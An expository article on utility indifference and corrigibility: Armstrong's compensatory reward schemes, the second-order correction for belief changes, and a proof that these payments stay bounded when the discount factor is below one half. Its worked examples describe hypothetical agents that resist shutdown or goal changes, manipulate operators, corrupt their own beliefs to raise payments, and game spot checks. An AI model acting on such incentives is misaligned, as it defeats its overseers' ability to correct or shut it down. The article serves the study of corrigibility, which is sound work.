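# How discount rates decide whether corrections to an agent's incentives stay bounded

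## Discounted reward and payments that offset a change of goal

Utility indifference is a method for making an AI agent neutral about a change in its goal. When the change comes, the agent receives a payment equal to what it stands to lose, so it has no reason to block the change or bring it about. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the method in 2010 to keep a powerful AI system open to shutdown. In 2016 he sketched an extended version with a second kind of payment, and noted that these payments stay bounded if each step of delay removes more than half of a reward's weight. This condition comes from the mathematics of discounted reward, which is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by numerical reward.

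### Reward, policy and value

At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A reward function encodes the goal by setting the reward for each action in each situation. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define as a map from everything the agent has observed and done so far to probabilities over its next action.

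The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the weight of a payoff one period later relative to a payoff now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away, 0.81 at two steps and about 0.35 at ten. Adding up a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on with these weights gives the discounted return:

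G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy under a given reward function is the agent's expected return from following it. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Besides expressing impatience, discounting makes it possible to compare policies by their total reward when an agent runs forever. Without it, an agent that earns something at every step would collect an infinite total under many different policies. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the infinite sum converges when γ is below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the most the agent can collect is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). This maximum is 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

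The same figure is a rough planning horizon. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight at γ = 0.9, and the first two carry 75% at γ = 0.5.

Much of the early work on indifference uses utility functions instead of reward functions. A utility function scores a whole history, and a discounted sum of rewards is one such score. Below, u and v can stand for either kind of function.

### Why an agent resists a new goal

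For example, a warehouse robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 might have the goal u of sorting parcels. Sorting earns it 0.8 per step under u, so keeping u is worth 0.8/(1−0.9) = 8. Its operators may switch it to the goal v of sweeping the floor, which would earn it 0.3 per step under v, for a value of 3. Sweeping earns nothing under u.

If the robot rates its future by u alone, it loses the full 8 in the switch, because afterward it will sort no parcels. It therefore has a reason to hide from the operators or disable whatever mechanism performs the switch. An agent with almost any other goal would have a similar reason, because a goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps pursuing it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, compares this to offering a person a pill that would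 make them enjoy murder. The future self would be content, but the present self makes the decision and refuses.

One could instead build the robot to count the reward it will actually collect, under whichever goal is then in force. It would then lose 5 from the switch instead of 8, and would still resist. If sweeping were the easier job and earned 0.95 per step, the robot would gain 1.5 from the switch and would try to provoke it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split over whether it should produce cakes or deaths, and can make one cake or three deaths. It foresees that if it asks, its programmers will say "cake". Asking then yields 1 (one cake at full weight), while not asking yields 1.5 (three deaths at half weight). So the agent does not ask, even though it would faithfully adopt the answer.

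An obvious fix is a flat bonus for accepting the change. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined the equivalent for a shutdown button, a fixed payoff for shutting down once someone has pressed it. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the payoff is low enough, and to make one more likely if it is high enough. The second failure may be more alarming, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

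Their argument gives exact thresholds for the robot's bonus. Suppose the operators will make the switch with probability 0.5, and that by giving up 0.2 of its value under u the robot can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The robot then gains by obstructing the operators if the bonus is below 4.55, and by encouraging them if it is above 5.05. Between the two, it leaves them alone. This safe range exists only because manipulating the operators reduces the robot's value under u. If the robot gives up only 0.02, the range shrinks to between 4.955 and 5.005, and if it gives up nothing, the only safe bonus is exactly 5.

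A bonus that is correct at first can become wrong when circumstances change. If the sorting machinery breaks down and u is now worth only 4, a bonus of 5 makes the switch worth 3 + 5 = 8, so the robot has an incentive to seek it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of MIRI's online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that any one-off rescaling of the two goals can work only until the agent's options change.

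### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) proposed letting the payment vary with the agent's prospects. *Utility indifference* starts with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns on humanity. An ordinary agent would plan to seize the detonator first. An agent that valued its own destruction as highly as success would have no reason to do so.

To get there he takes a random event X, such as a quantum measurement that triggers the explosives, and groups together all possible futures with the same past up to X. Let U(E₁) be the average utility of the futures in one group where X happens, and U(E₀) the average where it does not. Every future with X then has its utility changed from u to

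u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average utility over the futures with X is now U(E₀), the same as over the futures without it. If X has probability p, the expected utility of the group is p·U(E₀) + (1−p)·U(E₀) = U(E₀), so the agent can't gain or lose expected utility by changing p. Much of the adjustment's appeal was that nobody needs to understand u to make it.

Five years later Armstrong adapted the formula to a change of goal. A signal tells the agent to move from u to v, and the signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that it fails. On the change, the agent begins to maximise v and also receives

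C = E(u | u→u) − E(v | u→v),

where E stands for an expectation. This is the compensatory reward: what the agent could have expected under u had the goal stayed, minus what it can expect under v. The first term removes the reason to resist and the second removes the reason to seek the change. C is a fixed sum once the agent has it, so it has no influence on which later actions are best, and the agent goes on to pursue v wholeheartedly.

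For the robot, C = 8 − 3 = 5. If the switch happens with probability p, the robot can expect (1−p)·8 + p·(3 + 5) = 8, whatever p is. If the switch lies some steps in the future, discounting shrinks both branches by the same factor and they stay equal. The difference from a flat bonus of 5 appears once circumstances vary:

| Situation | Value if u stays | Value under v | C | Total after the switch, with C | Total after the switch, with a flat 5 |
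|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Sorting machinery fails | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Sweeping becomes easy | 8 | 9.5 | −1.5 | 8 | 14.5 |
| Robot gives up 0.5 under u to prepare for sweeping | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

With the payment C, the total after the switch always equals the value of staying. C can be negative, as when sweeping becomes easy. In the last row, preparing for the new job leaves the robot with 7.5 instead of 8, so it will not prepare, and it behaves as a pure parcel sorter until the switch.

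Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in an example where the values follow from the model. A robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the visitors are adults, and judging age by looks is correct two times in three. Humans spot-check the robot's decisions 1% of the time, and it loses 1 if they catch a wrong one. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough yields about 0.50 per visitor, while giving them to everybody yields 0.99, so the robot chooses the second. A compensatory reward between the two jobs offsets the reward from serving drinks, so that reward no longer affects decisions at the door and the robot goes back to judging by looks.

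Armstrong attaches two conditions to his result. First, the agent's utility must be bounded, which discounting ensures if rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both terms of C lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the absolute value of C cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). Second, the agent is neutral only about changes that its designers built it to accept, so it would still resist a thief who tried to reprogram it.

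### Indifference and corrigibility

An agent that is neutral about a switch is also neutral about whether the switch works. Suppose the robot can gain 0.1 under u by destroying its ability to sweep, which lowers v from 3 to 0. C and the total after the switch both rise to 8.1, so the robot takes the action. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their version of the scheme, the agent will not give up any value under its first goal, however small, to avoid a loss under the second, however large. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery will not spend a minute making the machines obey a shutdown command. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the second goal, since whatever hurts that goal raises the payment.

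Soares and colleagues also found that their version rewards the agent for acting as if it could control chance events. They compute the first term of the payment conditional on the button not being pressed. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent can build a device that presses the button on tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the plan scores 10 instead of the toss's actual expected value of 5.

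Armstrong's randomly failing signal avoids this trap, as he explains in the discussion under his post *Double indifference is better indifference*. On tails the arm presses the button, and the payment is the expected value of u if the button had been pressed and the signal had then failed. That value is zero, so the plan scores 5, the same as leaving the coin alone. The agent still behaves oddly in one way, accepting bets at any odds that its goal will never change, because it plans as if the signal will fail.

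These defects help explain a dispute over the word "corrigibility". Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these behaviors in any new agents it builds. When Armstrong published *Double Corrigibility* in May 2016 and used "corrigibility" for the payment scheme itself, a MIRI researcher objected in the comments that the word names the "broad vague problem that 'utility indifference' was but one attempt to solve". Armstrong agreed to change his usage, and his replacement post has "indifference" in the title.

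The objection seems right, because an indifferent agent does little to keep its own off-switch working. The mathematics of payments requires only a narrower definition, under which an agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid shutdown or a change of goal that arrives through designated channels.

### The estimator behind the payment

Both terms of C are expectations. In these schemes the agent computes them with its own estimator, the part of it that assigns probabilities and expected values. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, writes the payment as a difference between two values and specifies that they are "the agent's own valuation". A payment based on anyone else's valuation might not offset the loss the agent expects. For example, if an outside auditor set the robot's payment at 4 while the robot's estimator put the loss at 5, the robot would still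 expect to lose 1 by the switch and would still have a reason to prevent it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their proofs that the agent knows the true model of its world, and add that the calculation must use the agent's model even where that model is wrong. A real agent's estimator is an approximation that changes as the agent learns, partly through what the agent chooses to do. The robot's payment is 5 because its estimator returned 8 for sorting and 3 for sweeping. If the estimator had returned 9 and 2, the payment would be 7, even with no change in the warehouse. The compensatory reward removes the agent's stake in which goal it has but gives it a stake in the estimator, which matters if the agent can change the estimator.

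## Constructed examples of agents that gain by changing their own beliefs

Armstrong showed how an agent could profit from such a change in *Example of double indifference*, a post from May 2017 built around a single coin toss. The agent starts with a goal u that is worth 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The goal v has these values reversed. Nothing the agent does can affect the coin, and with so few steps discounting plays no role. Events run as follows:

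1. The agent keeps its estimator or swaps it for another.
2. The operators change the goal from u to v, and the agent receives the compensatory reward C, as calculated by the estimator it has at that moment.
3. Nothing happens (a later version of the example fills this step).
4. The coin lands, and the agent collects whatever v is worth.

The agent knows this timetable from the start.

### The coin toss

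The agent's first estimator gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the available alternative gives it a probability of 1. C is the expected value of u minus the expected value of v, so it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under the first estimator and 1 − 0 = 1 under the alternative.

At step 1 the agent still judges its options with the fair-coin estimator. It expects 0.5 from v whatever it does, because changing its beliefs doesn't affect the coin. It expects 0.5 in total if it keeps its estimator and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if it swaps, so it swaps and becomes certain of something it has no evidence for.

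Armstrong notes that this result does not depend on whether the coin is fair. It depends on the agent making its choice with one estimator and being paid according to another. An estimator that assigns heads a probability q sets C at q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the payment rises with q and is largest when the estimator is certain of heads.

### The cost of bad decisions

An agent needs its beliefs to make decisions, which is a reason not to wreck them, but in the example so far it has nothing left to decide after step 1. Armstrong therefore adds a side bet at step 3. The agent can press a button that takes a stake from it and awards a prize if the coin lands tails. The bet counts equally under u and v.

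Suppose the stake is 0.2 and the prize is 0.6. The bet is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 under the fair-coin estimator, so the agent accepts it. Under the sure-of-heads estimator, the agent would expect to lose 0.2 and refuse. C stays the same in both cases because the bet adds equally to both goals. The agent now expects 0.6 if it keeps its estimator and still expects 1.5 if it swaps, so it swaps, giving up a bet worth 0.1 for a payment of 1.

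Larger stakes can deter the agent from swapping its estimator. If the bet costs 4 and pays 12, its expected profit is 2, so keeping the estimator yields 2.5 and swapping yields 1.5. But the agent may have more than two estimators available. With one that gives heads a probability of 0.65, it would still accept the bet, because 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 exceeds the stake of 4. That estimator would also set C at 0.3, for a total of 2.8. The agent does best by distorting its beliefs up to the point where its decisions would start to suffer. Armstrong had predicted this a year earlier in *Double Corrigibility*, writing that the agent "won't mangle it completely, but it certainly can twist it a bit".

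The need to make good decisions protects only the beliefs that those decisions depend on. The first term of C is especially vulnerable because it estimates how well the agent would have done under its old goal, and few of the agent's decisions are likely to depend on this estimate once the goal has changed.

### Two more cases

Armstrong had already given an even simpler example in May 2016, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as sending out actions and receiving observations and rewards in return. AIXI predicts its observations with a fixed mixture of hypotheses. No computer could calculate this mixture, so Armstrong replaced it with estimators that the agent's actions can change.

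The example lasts three turns. On the first, the agent either keeps its original estimator or replaces it with a second one. On the second, an observation changes its reward function from r₁ to r₂. On the third, it makes a final observation. According to the original estimator, the final observation is certain to be worth 1 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, so the agent receives compensation of 1 − 0 = 1. According to the replacement, it is worth 0 under both, so the compensation is 0. The agent's actions don't affect its environment, so its ordinary reward is the same either way, and only the compensation can make one choice better than the other.

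In this example, the agent gains by keeping its current estimator, so it would refuse the replacement even if the replacement were more accurate. The same flaw can therefore lead agents to reject good estimators as well as adopt bad ones.

Schemes for several agents have the same weakness. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars training on an icy track for a race elsewhere. When one skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so each car learns to force its rival onto the ice to win. Armstrong's remedy is to adjust both cars' rewards. A car with a 40% chance of winning would be certain to win once its rival was braked, so it receives −0.6, which keeps its expected reward at 0.4.

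He takes the cars' probabilities as given. But suppose the payments followed each car's own estimates, and the car could first adopt an estimator that gave it a 90% chance of winning a clean race. The adjustment would shrink to −0.1. By the car's current estimates, pushing its rival onto the ice would then be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.4 for racing fairly.

### What an agent needs to use the loophole

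The coin toss example is enough to show that a loophole exists, but it gives very little information about how often a real agent could use it. Armstrong gives his agent an action that replaces its estimator, advance notice of the change of goal, and exact knowledge of what each estimator will return. He also simplifies the way estimators assess one another, a shortcut he calls "illegitimate in general". An agent that didn't know exactly what each estimator would return might miss the beneficial swap or misjudge it.

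In the discussion under *Double indifference is better indifference*, he argues that the problem is worth taking seriously because any real estimator will be a limited approximation, so it is at least conceivable that the agent will change it. That seems right, but an agent that updates its beliefs may not be able to choose the update that benefits it most.

The incentive also depends on how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents whose rewards depend on their own beliefs, and compares two ways of planning when the model that produces those beliefs may change. An agent that takes the change into account may have a reason to preserve its current model, so that its later actions keep serving its current objective. If the agent instead ignores the change, it plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions. It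 then has no reason to influence its future model, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

In the coin toss, this second way of planning closes the loophole if the agent also values future payments by its current estimator. The agent would then expect C to be 0 whichever estimator it adopted. But it would also expect to accept the side bet either way, and would expect 0.6 in both cases. The agent therefore doesn't corrupt its beliefs for gain, but it has no reason to protect or improve them either.

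### A payment for changing estimators

Armstrong's solution is a second payment for changes of estimator, which should offset only the part of the difference in expected value that comes from later compensatory rewards. In *Double indifference is better indifference*, he rejects compensating the agent for the whole difference, as for a change of goal. That would cancel the benefit of a more accurate estimator along with the benefit of a distorted one, and he wanted to keep the agent's interest in accurate beliefs.

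This is the second-order correction, D. Write ρ for the current estimator, ρ′ for the one the agent might adopt, and C for the sum of all later compensatory rewards. In the first version, from *Double Corrigibility*, an agent that changes ρ to ρ′ receives

D = E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ) − E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ′).

The first term is the compensation the agent would expect if it kept its estimator, and the second is what it expects after the change. The old estimator calculates both. For a swap to the sure-of-heads estimator, D = 0 − 1 = −1. Without the side bet, this correction lowers the agent's total after swapping from 1.5 to 0.5, which is also its total if it keeps its estimator. It has no reason to swap, and no reason to refuse because it has no decisions left to make. With the small side bet restored, keeping the estimator is worth 0.6 and swapping is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps its estimator.

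In the 2017 post, the first term is the compensation that the old estimator would set after the swap, instead of the compensation the agent would get without a swap. The two versions give the same numbers here.

Armstrong then tests whether D leaves room for improvement by offering the agent a third estimator that predicts the toss almost perfectly, with a slight bias toward heads. A bias toward tails makes the effect easier to see. Suppose a more accurate estimator makes a definite prediction shortly before step 2. It predicts tails for every toss that will land tails and for one in five that will land heads. Under the fair-coin estimator, it is therefore expected to be right 90% of the time and to predict tails 60% of the time. C is 1 when it predicts heads and −1 when it predicts tails, so C averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The agent now takes the side bet only when the estimator predicts tails,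 which raises the bet's expected profit from 0.1 to 0.18.

The table gives each option's worth at step 1, as judged by the fair-coin estimator:

| Estimator adopted | v and side bet | C | Total with C only | D | Total with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (no change) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sure of heads | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Sharper, biased toward tails | 0.68 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

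With C alone, the agent ranks the estimators in reverse, preferring the one that makes the worst decisions and rejecting the one that makes the best. With D added, each total equals the agent's expected payoff from the coin and the bet, so it adopts the sharper estimator for its accuracy. If that estimator's errors were balanced between heads and tails, the expected C would be 0 and the agent would not need D.

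Armstrong points out that D removes only the advantages the agent can foresee with the old estimator, because that estimator calculates D. If a swap turns out to be profitable in a way the agent did not expect, D will not have offset the profit, but the agent will not have made the swap to gain that profit.

### Why each correction must cover later corrections

D is a reward, so an agent can plan to collect it. To show this, Armstrong adds a first step in which the agent already has a better but biased estimator and can swap it for the fair-coin one.

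This trade can benefit the agent, even though it looks foolish. Suppose the agent has the sharper estimator from the table and swaps it for the fair-coin estimator at step 0. At step 1 it judges with the fair-coin estimator, which assigns 0.68 to the sharper one and 0.60 to itself. The agent therefore swaps back before it has any real decision to make, and receives a D of 0.2 for doing so. If it had kept the sharper estimator throughout, it would have made the same decisions and received the same C, but no D.

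The first version of D does not prevent this detour. It compares the compensatory rewards with and without the swap at step 0, and they are identical because the sharper estimator sets C in both cases. So D at step 0 is zero, and the agent gains a net 0.2 by giving up its sharper estimator and then taking it back.

Armstrong's remedy is to make each D subtract the later ones as well. In the full version, an agent that changes ρ to ρ′ receives

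D = E_ρ(C as ρ would set it) − E_ρ(C as actually paid) − E_ρ(all later D).

All three expectations assume that the change to ρ′ goes ahead. The last two terms cancel every later correction the agent expects, of either kind. The first term restores the compensatory rewards at the level the old estimator would have given, because the agent needs those rewards to stay neutral about the coming change of goal. At step 0 the first two terms are equal, and the later D is 0.2. The agent therefore receives −0.2 for giving up the sharper estimator and 0.2 for taking it back, so it gains nothing from the detour.

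Armstrong argues that defining D in terms of D is recursive but not circular, because each D depends only on later ones. In the example, step 1 is the agent's last chance to change its estimator, so the D at that step has no later D to subtract. It comes to 0.2 from the compensatory rewards alone. That number then goes into the calculation for step 0, and if there were an earlier step, its D would depend on both. D can always be calculated backward in this way if the agent has a last possible change.

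An agent that runs forever has no last change to start from, so each of its corrections must offset an endless series of later ones, each of which offsets a series of its own. *Double indifference is better indifference* gives bounded utilities with a finite number of possible changes as a case where the sums converge, and leaves other cases for later work. When the number of possible changes is unlimited, the size of D depends on how quickly discounting shrinks later corrections.

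## The proof that a discount factor below one half is enough

Armstrong's 2016 sketch for AIXI covers this endless case. The agent's goal can change after any observation, and its estimator can change after any action. Every reward function gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent receives both a C and a D at each step, though C is zero whenever the goal stays the same.

### The recursion

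To isolate the effect of changing estimators, Armstrong adds up the present and future C's in two ways, discounting both sums as usual:

- S_true is the total the agent expects to receive, with each C set by whichever estimator it will have at the time.
- S_current is the total it would expect if its present estimator set every C.

The present estimator makes both forecasts, and they agree if the agent never changes estimators. The gap between them, b = S_current − S_true, is negative when a change of estimator would raise the agent's compensation. In the coin toss, switching to the sure-of-heads estimator raised C from 0 to 1, so b was −1.

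D pays the agent b and takes away all the D's still to come. With Eₜ for an expectation under the estimator the agent has at step t, the verbal definition in *Double indifference is better indifference* translates into symbols as

Dₜ = bₜ − Eₜ[γDₜ₊₁ + γ²Dₜ₊₂ + γ³Dₜ₊₃ + …].

If the later D's and S_true move to the left-hand side, the equation reads

S_true + Dₜ + Eₜ[γDₜ₊₁ + γ²Dₜ₊₂ + …] = S_current.

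The agent therefore expects its two kinds of payment to add up to S_current. Its present estimator sets this total throughout, so the agent cannot gain compensation by acquiring a different one.

Setting γ to 1 gives back the undiscounted formula that closed the detour in *Example of double indifference*.

### Bounding each term

The bound on D follows in five steps:

1. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, |C| is at most 1/(1−γ), as before.
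2. S_true and S_current each add up one C per step with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights total 1/(1−γ), so each sum is at most 1/(1−γ)² in size.
3. The gap b is the difference between the two sums, and they could have opposite signs. So |b| is at most B = 2/(1−γ)².
4. Let M be the largest size that D reaches in any situation. The later D's have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which total γ/(1−γ). Together they contribute at most [γ/(1−γ)]·M.
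5. No D can therefore exceed B + [γ/(1−γ)]·M. This holds for the largest D too, so M ≤ B + [γ/(1−γ)]·M.

Write q for the ratio γ/(1−γ). It is below 1 exactly when γ is smaller than 1−γ, which means when γ is below one half. In that case, moving qM to the left gives M(1−q) ≤ B. Since 1−q equals (1−2γ)/(1−γ), the result is

M ≤ 2 / [(1−γ)(1−2γ)].

If q is 1 or more, the left-hand side is zero or negative, and the inequality holds however large M is.

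| γ | Most reward the agent can collect, 1/(1−γ) | Bound on the gap b | Ratio q | Bound on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 3.6 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5.6 | 0.67 | 16.7 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 7.7 | 0.96 | 196 |

Between the first row and the last, the bound on b roughly doubles, while the bound on D grows 37-fold, almost entirely because of the later D's. The bound on D is 2/(1−2γ) times the most reward the agent could ever collect. In the three rows, that multiple is 4, 10 and 100. At γ = 0.499, the bound is nearly 2,000, while the maximum reward is about 2. If the worst case were realistic, a designer who wanted payments on the same scale as ordinary rewards would need a discount factor well below one half.

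The bound on D is probably not tight, because the bound on b is looser than necessary. S_true and S_current both start with the same present C, which cancels in their difference. This lowers every bound on D by a factor of γ, to about 1.3, 6.7 and 96. Step 2 also allows for the largest possible C at every step. In *Double Corrigibility*, Armstrong observed that compensation for a series of goal changes mostly cancels, leaving the value expected under the first goal minus the value expected under the last. But these refinements all reduce B without changing q, so the limit on the discount factor stays at one half.

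Armstrong himself stated the bounds in steps 1 and 2, on the condition that the estimators are "sensible". An estimate of 50 for a reward function that never exceeds 1 would violate the bound in step 1. Step 4 needs a similar condition on forecasts of payments. If no D can exceed 5, an estimator must not forecast a D of 8.

### Where the one half comes from

Each D offsets later D's, which offset still later ones, so the recursion has levels. The lowest level is b, which corrects for changes in C, and each level above it corrects for the corrections one level down. Each level is at most q times the size of the one below it, because the later steps together have q times the weight of the present step. The ratio q is 0.67 at γ = 0.4, 1.5 at γ = 0.6 and 9 at γ = 0.9. After ten levels, the worst case has shrunk to under 2% of B at γ = 0.4, but it has grown to 58 times B at γ = 0.6 and about 3.5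 billion times B at γ = 0.9.

At γ = 0.5, the later steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, the weight of the present step. When γ is below one half, they add up to less than 1, so compensating for all later corrections takes a smaller correction than the original one.

Counting the routes by which a future gap can affect the present D gives the same limit. A gap three steps ahead has four routes: directly, through the D one step ahead, through the D two steps ahead, or through both in turn. Each additional step doubles the number of routes and multiplies the discount weight by γ, so it multiplies the combined weight by 2γ. The total over all steps is finite if 2γ is below 1, which means γ is below one half.

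### Contraction mappings

The five steps prove the bound only if M is finite, because an infinite M would also satisfy the inequality in step 5. They also don't prove that any set of payments satisfies the recursion.

A standard theorem about contractions settles both questions. A contraction is a rule that multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed number below 1. We can treat the right-hand side of the recursion as a rule for improving guesses. It takes a guess at D for every situation the agent could be in and returns the D that the formula gives if all later D's match the guess. A correct set of payments is a fixed point, meaning a guess that the rule returns unchanged.

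Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any situation. The gap b is the same for both, so subtracting one output from the other cancels it and leaves the discounted sum of the differences between the later D's, which is at most q·d. When γ is below one half, q is below 1, so the rule is a contraction. At γ = 0.4, two guesses that start 10 apart are at most 6.7 apart after one round, 4.4 after two, and 0.1 after twelve.

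In 1922, Stefan Banach stated the theorem that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating the rule from any starting guess leads to it. Each round moves the guess at most q times as far as the previous round did, and q is less than 1, so the total distance is finite and the guesses converge. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, the rule would leave them d apart but also bring them to within q·d of each other, which is possible only if d is zero.

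The theorem also requires the limit of a sequence of bounded guesses to be bounded. It is, because the sequence converges uniformly across situations. So for every γ below one half, the recursion has exactly one bounded solution, and that solution satisfies the bounds in the table.

This result goes a little further than Armstrong did. He wrote that D seems to remain bounded for γ below 0.5 and that general convergence results are harder to get. He also warned that his arguments needed checking and thought the formulas could probably be simplified.

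The proof still assumes that estimators treat the expected difference between two quantities as the difference between their expectations, and that they can forecast what other estimators will calculate. It doesn't explain how they would make these forecasts. Armstrong noted that a full account of estimators estimating one another would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns beliefs about the results of calculations that nobody has yet carried out.

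### The Bellman equation contracts for every γ below 1

A limit of one half is unusual in reinforcement learning, where discount factors of 0.9 or 0.99 cause no trouble of this kind. The standard recursion is the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next situation. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Iteration*, writes the right-hand side as an operator, which turns one guess at the values into another:

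(TV)(s) = expected reward in s + γ · (expected V of the next situation).

If two guesses at V differ by at most d, the rule's outputs differ by at most γ·d, so the rule is a contraction whenever γ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, two guesses that start 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one round and 8.1 after two. Armstrong's rule can move the same two guesses 90 apart after one round and 810 after two.

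The Bellman equation needs only one future term, because the value of the next situation already includes every reward after it. D is a single payment, so Armstrong's formula needs a separate term to offset each later D. The combined weight of these terms is γ/(1−γ) instead of γ.

Each of the two sums of C's follows a recursion like the Bellman equation, equaling the present C plus γ times the expected sum from the next step onward. No C depends on later C's, so both sums stay bounded for every γ below 1. An agent that received only C and no D would not face the one-half limit.

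### Blackwell's test and the minus sign

Economists often prove that a rule is a contraction with a test that David Blackwell published in 1965. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, present it as two conditions:

- The rule preserves order. If one guess is at least as high as another in every situation, its output is too.
- Adding a constant c ≥ 0 to a guess raises the output by at most βc, for some fixed β below 1.

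If two guesses v and w differ by at most d, then v is nowhere higher than w + d. The rule preserves order, so the output for v is nowhere higher than the output for w + d. By the second condition, the output for w + d is at most the output for w plus βd. The same argument works with v and w exchanged, so the outputs for v and w differ by at most βd.

The Bellman equation passes easily. Higher future values raise the present value, and adding c to all of them raises it by γc.

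Armstrong's rule fails the order condition because it subtracts its own future values, so if every later D rises by 1, the present D falls by q. The rule satisfies the discounting condition at every discount factor, since that condition limits only how much the output can rise. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every guessed value lowers the output by 9. The discounting condition permits this, even though the two outputs are nine times as far apart as the two guesses. Anyone who checked the discounting condition and assumed the order condition held would wrongly conclude that Armstrong's rule is a contraction for all γ.

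The direct calculation with q avoids this mistake because it uses only the sizes of the differences. Sargent and Stachurski also give a more general condition for a finite number of situations, which does not require the rule to preserve order. Suppose the difference between two outputs is never larger than the difference between the inputs multiplied by a matrix L of nonnegative weights. The rule then has a unique fixed point if the spectral radius of L is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor when L multiplies a list of numbers repeatedly.

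For Armstrong's rule, each row of L corresponds to one situation and contains the discounted weights that the estimator in that situation gives to later ones. Every row sums to γ/(1−γ). When all rows of a nonnegative matrix have the same sum, its spectral radius equals that sum, so the more general condition gives the same limit of one half.

### Discount factors of one half and above

The contraction theorem can't be extended to larger discount factors. If one guess is higher than another by 1 everywhere, then after n rounds of Armstrong's rule the two differ by qⁿ in every situation. When γ is one half or more, that difference never shrinks, and measuring distance differently does not help.

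But a rule that is not a contraction can still have a bounded fixed point. In the simplest case, b is zero in every situation, so D = 0 solves the recursion at any discount factor. Repeating the rule from another guess might never lead to that solution, but the payments would still be well defined.

Dynamic programming, the branch of mathematics that includes the Bellman equation, offers more substantial examples. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) describe contraction as the standard way to prove the field's main results and show that a weaker property, which they call global stability, can take its place. Global stability requires the rule for each policy to have a single fixed point that every starting guess eventually approaches, no matter how slowly.

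In one of their applications, a statistician pays for each observation and must decide when to stop and choose between two hypotheses. This problem has no discounting, so the usual contraction argument does not apply. They still prove that an optimal policy exists and that the standard algorithms find it, provided the two hypotheses make different predictions.

Their theorems cover only rules that preserve order, so they don't apply to Armstrong's recursion. For γ of one half or more, his rule isn't globally stable anyway, because guesses that start a constant distance apart never converge to each other. Still, the examples show that a failed contraction test is weak evidence that a problem has no solution.

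Economics has a recursion of almost the same form in which the discount factor does have to stay below a limit. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) models a generation that cares about its own consumption and about the total well-being of every later generation, including each later generation's concern for its own descendants. The model applies a function G to the well-being of the generation t steps ahead and gives the result a weight of αᵗ. For an endless line of generations, the slope of G has to stay below (1−α)/α. If G returns well-being unchanged, its slope is 1, so α has to be below one half.

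The reason is the doubling of routes described above. A grandmother cares about her granddaughter both directly and through her son, who cares about his daughter. With a slope of 1, her son's consumption has a weight of α, her granddaughter's 2α² and her great-granddaughter's 4α³. If each generation's own consumption is worth 1 and α is 0.4, the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.256 + … = 3. If α is 0.6, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.72 + 0.864 + …, and it is infinite because the terms keep growing.

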